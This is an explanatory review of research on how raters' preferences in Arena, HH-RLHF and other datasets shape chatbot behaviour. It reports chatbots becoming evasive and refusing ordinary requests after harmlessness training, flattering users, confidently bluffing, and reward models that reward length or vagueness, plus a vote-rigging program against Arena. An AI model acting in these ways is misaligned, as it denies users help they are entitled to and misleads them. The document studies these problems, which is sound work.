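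In 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from mid-2024, one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs. Voters chose the more structured answer 62% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.24 and a strength of 0.17. One answer was a clearer refusal than the other in only 7% of pairs, and voters chose the clearer refusal about one time in eight. That gives a κ of −0.75 but a strength of only −0.05. A strength near zero can therefore mean either that voters hardly care about a trait or that they care a great deal but the two answers seldom differ in it.

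Structured formatting had the highest strength in Arena, followed by length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving more examples (0.10) and making more confident statements (0.10). Concise answers (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admitting limitations or uncertainty (−0.05), refusing (−0.05) and ending with a follow-up question (−0.03) had the lowest. These traits overlap, since a longer answer has more room for examples. The calculation does not separate them, unlike the regression by Movva and colleagues, which controls for length.

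The reassuring result for factual correctness is one of the least reliable. One of the researchers checked the model's labels on 100 pairs of answers. When the researcher and the model both marked a trait as relevant, they agreed about 90% of the time on which answer was longer and 80% on which was more confident, but only 61% on which was more factually correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Findeis and colleagues also found that the model tended to label the same answers as correct, confident, long and well structured. Some of that overlap is probably real, but they note that the model's biases may exaggerate it.

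Their figures also contain some evidence of sycophancy. In about 5% of the Arena pairs, one answer agreed more with a user who was factually wrong, and voters chose that answer about 65% of the time. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts compared answers to prompts taken from existing collections, raters chose such answers only 32% of the time. This fits Schulman's suspicion that people are more easily flattered by answers to their own questions. But PRISM's annotators also wrote their own prompts, and they chose such answers 46% of the time, so something else about Arena must matter too.

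Voters' tastes also depend on the task. In Arena conversations about CVs and cover letters, they favoured longer answers (0.16), more structure (0.22) and more formal language (0.14). For professional e-mails, they favoured conciseness (0.10) and slightly disliked length (−0.03) and formality (−0.08). Someone who asks for an e-mail usually plans to send it, so they have to cut any padding first. Advice about a cover letter can be long without making the letter long, and the bullet points in the earlier example would probably do well in Arena. A chatbot that learned one rule about length from these votes would get the length wrong on some tasks.

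Hiring better-qualified raters only slightly weakens the preference for long, structured answers. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and the AI model GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of answers. The strength of the preference for longer answers was about 0.31 among the experts, 0.37 among the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, the figures were roughly 0.22, 0.26 and 0.29, so replacing people with the AI model made that preference stronger. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may rely more on simple rules of thumb.

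### Arena's corrections for style and sentiment

Arena has tried to remove some of these effects from its ranking. Findeis and colleagues mention two adjustments, one for style, which the site introduced in August 2024, and one for sentiment, which followed in April 2025. The style adjustment is the one mentioned earlier, which gives style its own score in the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + γ × (difference in style)

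Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and γ is the weight that voters put on style. Suppose that A's answers are usually longer than B's and that A wins 60% of the time, or log-odds of about 0.4. If the difference in length contributes 0.3, A's adjusted lead is only 0.1, and A should win about 52% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

This correction is sensible, but it treats useful detail the same as padding, so a model loses credit for longer answers even when they are more helpful. It also uses a single value of γ for all prompts, which assumes that voters' taste for length is the same everywhere, and the reversal for e-mails suggests that it isn't. And since the adjustment changes only the ranking, a developer who trains a chatbot on the original votes still trains it on the voters' taste for style.

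### Refusals in Arena

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on refusals. It covers 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the user asked a single question. Pasch distinguishes between ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, technical refusals, such as saying that the model has no access to current gold prices, and disclaimers, in which the chatbot gives a warning but still tries to answer. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, found that it chose the right category 88% of the time, and then applied it to the whole set.

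Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%, with the rest being losses or ties. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. But answers with an ethical disclaimer won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than ordinary answers did. Voters thus seem to object far more to getting no answer than to getting an answer with a warning.

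AI judges favor ethical refusals more often than human voters do. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons as human voters. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, against 8% with the human voters. Part of this gap arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, but it remains large when ties are excluded, with ethical refusals winning about 14% of human decisions, 38% of GPT-4o's and 32% of Llama's. For technical refusals, the three figures lie between 26% and 31%. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore produce a chatbot that refuses on ethical grounds more often than its users would like.

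### Do raters dislike refusals or just bad refusals?

All these results are correlations. Raters may reject a refusal because the chatbot misread a harmless request, as Llama 2 did when asked how to "kill" a Linux process, or because it lectured the user. Models that refuse often may also write worse answers overall. So raters could largely be penalizing poor refusals rather than refusal itself.

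Some evidence supports this view. Pasch reports that ethical refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, and when the reply was detailed and related to the request. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its replies, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%.

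Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to isolating the effect of refusals. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in logs of real conversations, checking whether the user sent another message after the first reply. Of the 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations with precise enough data, seven showed that a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect.

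This suggests that refusals put some users off, though not in every case. However, sending another message is a poor measure of satisfaction. In one of the six unclear cases, refusals appeared to lead to more messages, which Kireyev traced to users who kept retrying the refused request.

In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers, in which the chatbot made things up, than with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants still preferred the hallucinations. A rating can therefore favour an answer that is worse for the user than no answer.

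The objection matters less for predicting what a chatbot will learn. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that predicts raters' choices, whether or not that feature caused them. If most of the refusals in a dataset are clumsy, the reward model may learn to give refusals lower scores, including good ones.

### Changing the votes

Movva and colleagues examined the Arena pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest. They concluded that the chatbot was usually right to refuse and that the other answer, which voters overwhelmingly chose, was often unsafe. The case for refusing is clearer in some of their examples than in others. One user asked for a script that dwelt on the bodily functions of a character whom the refusing chatbot identified as a minor. Another asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. That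 request could pass for black comedy, and some people would call the refusal evasive.

At least some voters wanted the sexual content itself and were not just voting against refusals. Answers that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions had a win rate 14 points lower, and removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal did not change this gap.

The researchers then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models give the best answer the highest score. With the original votes, the reward model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes reversed, it was right on 46.2%, and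 its results in other areas, including maths and following instructions, showed no clear change.

The same 1,000 reversals also changed the Arena ranking. Of the 30 models ranked, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of votes, so the treatment of refusals can affect a model's position more than a real difference in the quality of its ordinary answers.

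It is less clear whose preferences the altered data represent. They are not those of the voters, who had asked for the content and chosen the answer that supplied it. Judged by liking and task success, the unsafe answer may well have served them better. The change mainly protects other people, such as those someone might hurt with the help of a harmful answer, and it protects the developer from blame. The higher score on the safety benchmark shows that the reward model now agrees more often with the benchmark's makers about when a chatbot should refuse. It is not direct evidence that users are better off.

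The change may still be justified, since a developer has good reasons not to give every user whatever they vote for. But reversing a vote records that someone preferred an answer they had rejected. The developer could instead delete the vote and limit harmful content through an explicit rule. A rule could also more easily distinguish the crash-survivor interview from the script about a child, which a reversal based only on the strength of a refusal feature does not do. Pasch declines to say whether human voters or AI judges are right about refusals, and the votes do not show which is right.

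## Why raters reward evasive and blunt answers

Preference datasets record what raters choose but not why. To find the reasons, researchers have given raters answers with known faults, asked them about the same answer twice, and compared their judgements with those of people who looked more carefully. Bluntness is easier to explain than evasiveness, because raters often can't check what they read and a confident answer gives them little reason to doubt it. The datasets showed that evasive replies usually lose comparisons, so raters who reward them tend to have a particular reason, such as their instructions.

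### A confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several chatbots summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the chatbots hidden instructions to sound either assertive and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and collected a third set of answers without such instructions. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table leaves out refusals.

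| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers reported a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When crowdworkers judged how many errors the answers contained, they put the three tones in exactly the wrong order. The cautious answers contained the fewest errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained the most.

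At these rates, for every 100 faulty answers of each kind that the researchers found, crowdworkers reported about 9 assertive ones and 57 cautious ones. Suppose these are a rater's chances of noticing an error (*d* in the earlier model of evasive and blunt replies). To make the scores match the value to the user, the rater would have to deduct about 21 points for each error caught in an assertive answer but only 2.5 for each one caught in a cautious answer, which real raters are unlikely to do.

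Carelessness does not explain the result very well. The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. In a companion experiment, the researchers included answers to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these answers as less factually accurate, although the facts in them had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect how they judge everything else about it.

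A separate group rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misreporting the source text lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, answers that seemed more assertive got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply seem more assertive.

The models date from 2023, so these results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of chatbots. The researchers also acknowledge that their own checks are not a strictly unbiased standard. But raters still face the same difficulty, which may have grown if the remaining errors are subtler.

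### Raters mark down doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and doubt ("maybe") in four datasets that had been used to train an open reward model. Texts that expressed doubt won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Plain statements also did better than texts that expressed certainty, so raters seem to penalise doubt more than they reward claims of confidence. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of these choices came from people.

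The reward model had learned the same order. For short phrases that introduce an answer, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

Raters may reward plain statements because people already take them as confident. In one study, 25 participants saw the start of an AI system's answer to a question about an obscure capital city and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of the plain openings, about 90% of those that expressed certainty, and about 10% of those that expressed doubt. A chatbot can therefore sound confident just by leaving out its caveats.

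Another experiment suggests that this preference can harm users. Participants played 50 rounds in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking the answer up. In one version, five of the early answers were wrong but sounded certain. In the rounds where the AI's confidence was accurate, these participants made the right decision 86% of the time. When the five misleading answers were instead right but sounded doubtful, participants recovered and later made the right decision 98% of the time. Overconfidence seems to have done more lasting damage than excessive doubt, though the exact figures are uncertain because each version had only 25 participants, all from the United States.

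Later research found that raters are also impressed by other signs of quality they can see at a glance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were more satisfied with longer answers and those with more references, even when their credibility was questionable. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on chatbots that search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chances of winning (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Voters can see right away that an answer has citations, but they have to open them to check whether they support it.

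Not all raters share this weakness for citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations and had a weaker preference for longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations overall and penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Raters' weakness for citations may depend on the subject and on how much they know about it.

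Using AI judges can replace one bias with another. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed a dataset of GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among answers of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the others. This preference for hedging could make a chatbot more evasive, as could AI judges' tolerance of ethical refusals.

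### Do raters favour agreement?

Raters may also choose an answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They fitted a regression to the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

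A more direct test used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains. A chatbot wrote persuasive paragraphs supporting each misconception and others correcting it. Five crowdworkers chose between the two kinds for each misconception, which gave 1,330 choices. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but it scored lower for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

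This test is weaker evidence than it seems that people prefer answers that agree with them. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. The researchers had also told them not to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore suggest difficulty checking answers more than a preference for agreement. The 95% figure may largely reflect how unhelpful a bare correction is. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, including the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

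In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a method that separates justified agreement from sycophancy. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored how much each answer agreed with it. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user's claim to the same degree.

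Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters favoured agreement by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and were right to do so. The preference was worrying when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases the difference was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. It was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones in Arena, but smaller for high-stakes claims in HH-RLHF.

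The high figure for Arena, where voters write their own prompts, fits Schulman's suspicion about flattery but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and models. Raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy in chatbots. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that three open models were already highly sycophantic before preference training.

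### Ratings without a settled preference

Raters sometimes have to score an answer they have no stable opinion of. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check for this before they combine people's ratings. They distinguish four kinds of response, drawing on decades of research into opinion surveys. They illustrate these with 44 cases in PRISM in which the same annotator rated an identical reply from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

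| Kind of response | What lies behind the score | Example, with one annotator's scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
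| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The reply about Kanye West shows how an evasive answer can get a high rating. The chatbot said it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires looking carefully at what they say and do. Raters may see this as balanced if they are thinking about fairness, or as a dodge if they wanted an answer. The same person apparently took both views on different occasions.

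The researchers propose four tests of whether a preference is real. A rater should give similar scores when the same item comes back later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when two answers appear in the opposite order. Their scores should also be coherent across different questions about the same value. Failing the first test suggests the rater has no preference, and failing the second suggests the rater made one up on the spot. None of the tests can detect when two raters consistently use "helpful" to mean different things.

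The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Such inconsistency can change the overall verdict. The paper reports that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. On 17 prompts, panels of the more consistent annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone. But panels of the less consistent ones did so on 11, so some reversals may come simply from changing who votes.

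According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. In the underlying analysis, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency in these two analyses is also questionable. It divides the variance of a person's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. A careful rater who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others very dangerous could therefore count as inconsistent. The examples of people contradicting themselves about the same reply are much stronger evidence.

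Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that the problem mainly affects ambiguous questions and those involving values. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

Giving raters more time may not help with such questions. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time, could ask for clarification, and judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, 17 of the 20 agreement scores were below 12.

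### Instructions, time and stakes

The conditions of the rating job, including its instructions, also influence what raters reward. Hosking and colleagues asked the people giving overall ratings to imagine that they had sent the prompt and consider how happy they would be with each answer. This measures how much raters like an answer, not whether it would work. Sharma and colleagues gave hardly any instructions beyond asking which answer was better.

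Instructions to raters can also encourage evasion. OpenAI's rule about rewarding humility may have contributed to InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball. A rater who follows such a rule may rate a reply highly even if they would find it irritating as a user.

Annotators may have little time to check answers. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to read the prompt, which could include a news article, and check both answers for at least seven kinds of error. Workers paid by the pair also earn more per hour if they skip looking up facts.

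Some tasks are too demanding for crowdwork. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to judge summaries. The study screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgements. That may be too sweeping, given how well Hosking's crowdworkers spotted misplaced answers, but the result shows that pay and screening do not guarantee careful reading.

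A bad answer rarely affects the annotators who rate it, and some Arena voters are only trying out the site. Zhao and colleagues tested how much careless voting could affect the Arena ranking. They replaced 10% of 55,000 published votes with random ones and tracked three of the 64 models. One rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third kept its rank. They could not estimate how many real voters are careless, because an honest vote on a close comparison can look the same as a random one.

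Hostile votes are more dangerous. A developer can write a program that recognises its own model's answers by how probable each word is under that model, and votes for them. In tests on three models, each rose at least four places when 10% of the votes favoured it in this way. The researchers also got a program past Arena's defences in October 2024. It submitted 100 prompts and voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

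Arena now has far more votes, which should make careless voting less of a problem. Random votes mostly pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so they narrow the gaps between models without favouring any model. The changes of five places were probably due largely to the small sample, in which the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. Having more votes does not cancel out hostile votes, because they all push in the same direction, but an attacker would need to cast more of them.

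### What better rating conditions could fix

The difficulty of checking answers mainly favours blunt answers, and better rating conditions could reduce that difficulty. Developers can hire people who know the subject, give them time and sources, and ask them about errors before an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings tracked errors more closely when raters had checked for them first. But checking first only makes raters give more weight to the errors they notice, and the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers even with a checklist.

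Developers can also test raters before hiring them. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15 people in each language judged how certain 15 answers sounded. The researchers kept the six whose judgements were closest to their own and used three of them. This works well for questions with a fairly clear answer, but for questions about values it could just select people who share the researchers' opinions.

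Raters' bias against expressions of doubt also leads them to favour blunt answers. This bias may be harder to remove because a rater can dislike hedging even when the hedge is correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognise the bias. They also consider reversing some of the recorded choices, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

If raters prefer agreement, a chatbot may learn to bluntly endorse a user's mistaken belief or to avoid mentioning the mistake. Having outside annotators judge the answers might help, although they know less about what the user needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data do not reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

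Raters without settled preferences do not consistently favour evasive or blunt answers. Repeating some items would at least reveal which ratings are unstable, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could then give less weight to unstable ratings or let raters say they have no preference, but more careful measurement cannot produce an opinion that a rater doesn't have.

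Instructions to reward caution or humility encourage annotators to favour evasive answers, and they are the easiest cause to change. Anthropic, for example, later told its annotators to prefer answers that were not evasive. But a simple rule against hedging may also lead annotators to penalise useful caveats. They need to know when a caveat would change what the user should do, and that often depends on facts missing from the prompt, such as whether a cover letter is for a university post.

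## What training on ratings does to a chatbot

A chatbot trained on raters' choices doesn't always pick up the preferences those choices show. To find out whether it does, researchers have to train a model and measure how its behaviour changes. Some of the earliest evidence came when researchers found, to their surprise, that chatbots trained to be harmless or modest had become evasive.

### How Anthropic's assistant became evasive

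*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant on human ratings. Paid annotators chatted with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any written task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke a harmful reply, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful answer, and training then treated the other answer as the better one. Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. HH-RLHF is the public version of this data.

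Anthropic's annotators mostly relied on their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained it too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. An assistant can probably get a very high harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving good help. During training, the harmlessness score rose to the upper end of the range found in the annotators' data,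 while the helpfulness score stayed well inside its range.

Anthropic's data collection method made this worse. Because annotators kept choosing the more harmful answer, their conversations became steadily more harmful, and the data contained few examples of how a good conversation about a harmful request might continue. The assistant learned what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request was harmful or talk the user out of it. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

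Training on the same comparisons could also make a model bluff. In one test, the reward model compared two answers about how US presidential elections work. The first was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to try Google. The second was a fluent explanation with mistakes, including the claim that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538). The reward model strongly preferred the second. This matches the bluffing in the earlier model of evasive and blunt replies. But it is only one example, and the researchers point out that people had written the bad answer, while the reward model had been trained only on answers written by chatbots.

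### What Constitutional AI changed

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) attributed the evasiveness to the annotators, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The paper also reported that the old assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had raised something objectionable.

Their new method still used people's comparisons for helpfulness, but an AI model now judged harm, guided by 16 written principles. In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then rewrote its reply to call the hacking an invasion of privacy and warn of legal trouble. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten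 answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. This gave 182,831 comparisons about harm, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest was ordinary RLHF.

The researchers describe the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant as virtually never evasive and illustrate this with sample replies. It still refused harmful requests, but discussed the subject and explained its objections. Raters also judged it more harmless than the older kind of assistant.

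In these comparisons, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This instruction applied only to the tests, so it did not make the new assistant less evasive. The older assistants were trained on human comparisons made before the instruction was introduced, and the new assistant learned about harm from the AI judge.

The instruction changed the test results. Late in its training, the older kind of assistant lost harmlessness points, which the researchers attribute to its growing evasiveness. Its harmlessness lead over an assistant trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the April paper. By December, raters had been told to mark down answers like "I can't answer that," which raters in April had no reason to do. Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of raters, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers.

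The new method could also be over-optimised. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases of comfort. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

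These results don't show that AI judges generally make chatbots less evasive. Pasch found that GPT-4o and Llama 3, as judges, chose ethical refusals more often than Arena voters did. In Anthropic's case, the written principles and rewritten answers gave the assistant examples of a good refusal, which the annotators' choices had not provided.

### Hedging in InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged about the cannonball because they had told annotators to reward humility. Another of their examples shows that a cautious tone doesn't guarantee a careful answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175-billion-parameter model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The model expressed uncertainty about the reason for eating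 socks but didn't question whether people should eat them.

The researchers blame this mistake on a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They did not test that explanation or the one about humility. To test the one about humility, they would have had to train a second model on the choices of annotators given different instructions. They say the exact effect of instructions on a model's behaviour needs more study. They picked these prompts to illustrate particular faults, so the examples don't show how common the faults were.

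Some of the caution was useful. In one test, the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were unsure of the answer. InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies instead of confident falsehoods, and did so more reliably than GPT-3. It also made up facts less often in tasks such as summarising a text. A developer who told annotators to stop rewarding humility might lose some of these benefits along with the hedging.

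### How much of the improvement is length?

Preference optimisation often makes answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the apparent improvement this explains. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD).

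The researchers grouped the answers from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, the reward model's scores should have risen within each group. If training had only made answers longer, scores within each group would have stayed the same, and the overall average would have risen because more answers fell into the longer, higher-scoring groups.

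They also trained models without any reward model. The reward in this case was

1 − |length / target length − 1|

The score is highest, at 1, when an answer has exactly the target length, whatever the answer contains. AI judges set up to imitate human raters then compared the trained models with the starting model.

| Dataset | Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | Share of the score increase not explained by length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
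|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On all three datasets, a reward that didn't depend on content did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. The 2% figure for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain, because few answers after training were as short as those before it. When the researchers used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept answers shorter, the figure rose to 15%.

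The AI judges' liking for long answers can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the model trained on length alone. Training on length without the penalty also worked less well on those two datasets. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by giving more description. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of it a person would have wanted to read.

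The raters preferred longer answers only mildly. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models trained on these ratings favored length much more strongly. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The models learned little from most of the comparisons, and they made their most confident predictions, including many that were badly wrong, when one answer was longer.

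Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies, but none worked on every dataset. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones clearly worked on Stack. The trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the AI judges preferred them to the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced data produced a reward model that was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still rose with length almost as steeply as before.

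### Vague, technical and flattering answers

Newer reward models have similar problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, by changing one feature of an answer at a time. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to make it longer, more structured, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. It then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair had been through the same kind of editing.

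For a question about the benefits of exercise, for instance, the specific answer explained that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one said that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. For each of the five features, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority's choice with the models' choices.

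Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They did best on structure, where they preferred lists about as often as the judges did.

The reward models' training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. When only one of two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models can turn small imbalances like this into much stronger preferences, as they seem to have done with length.

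This matters for vagueness because Arena voters dislike noncommittal answers. A developer could recruit raters who consistently prefer specific answers, train a reward model on their choices, and still end up rewarding the chatbot for being vague. Bharadwaj's team suggests this might happen because raters find it harder to prove a vague statement wrong, so vague answers may lose fewer comparisons than they should.

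GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers also used as judges, picked the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. So in this test, a developer who replaced human raters with one of these chatbots would have encouraged more flattery. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but often for different questions, and they disagreed with the majority of people on about 40% of the pairs.

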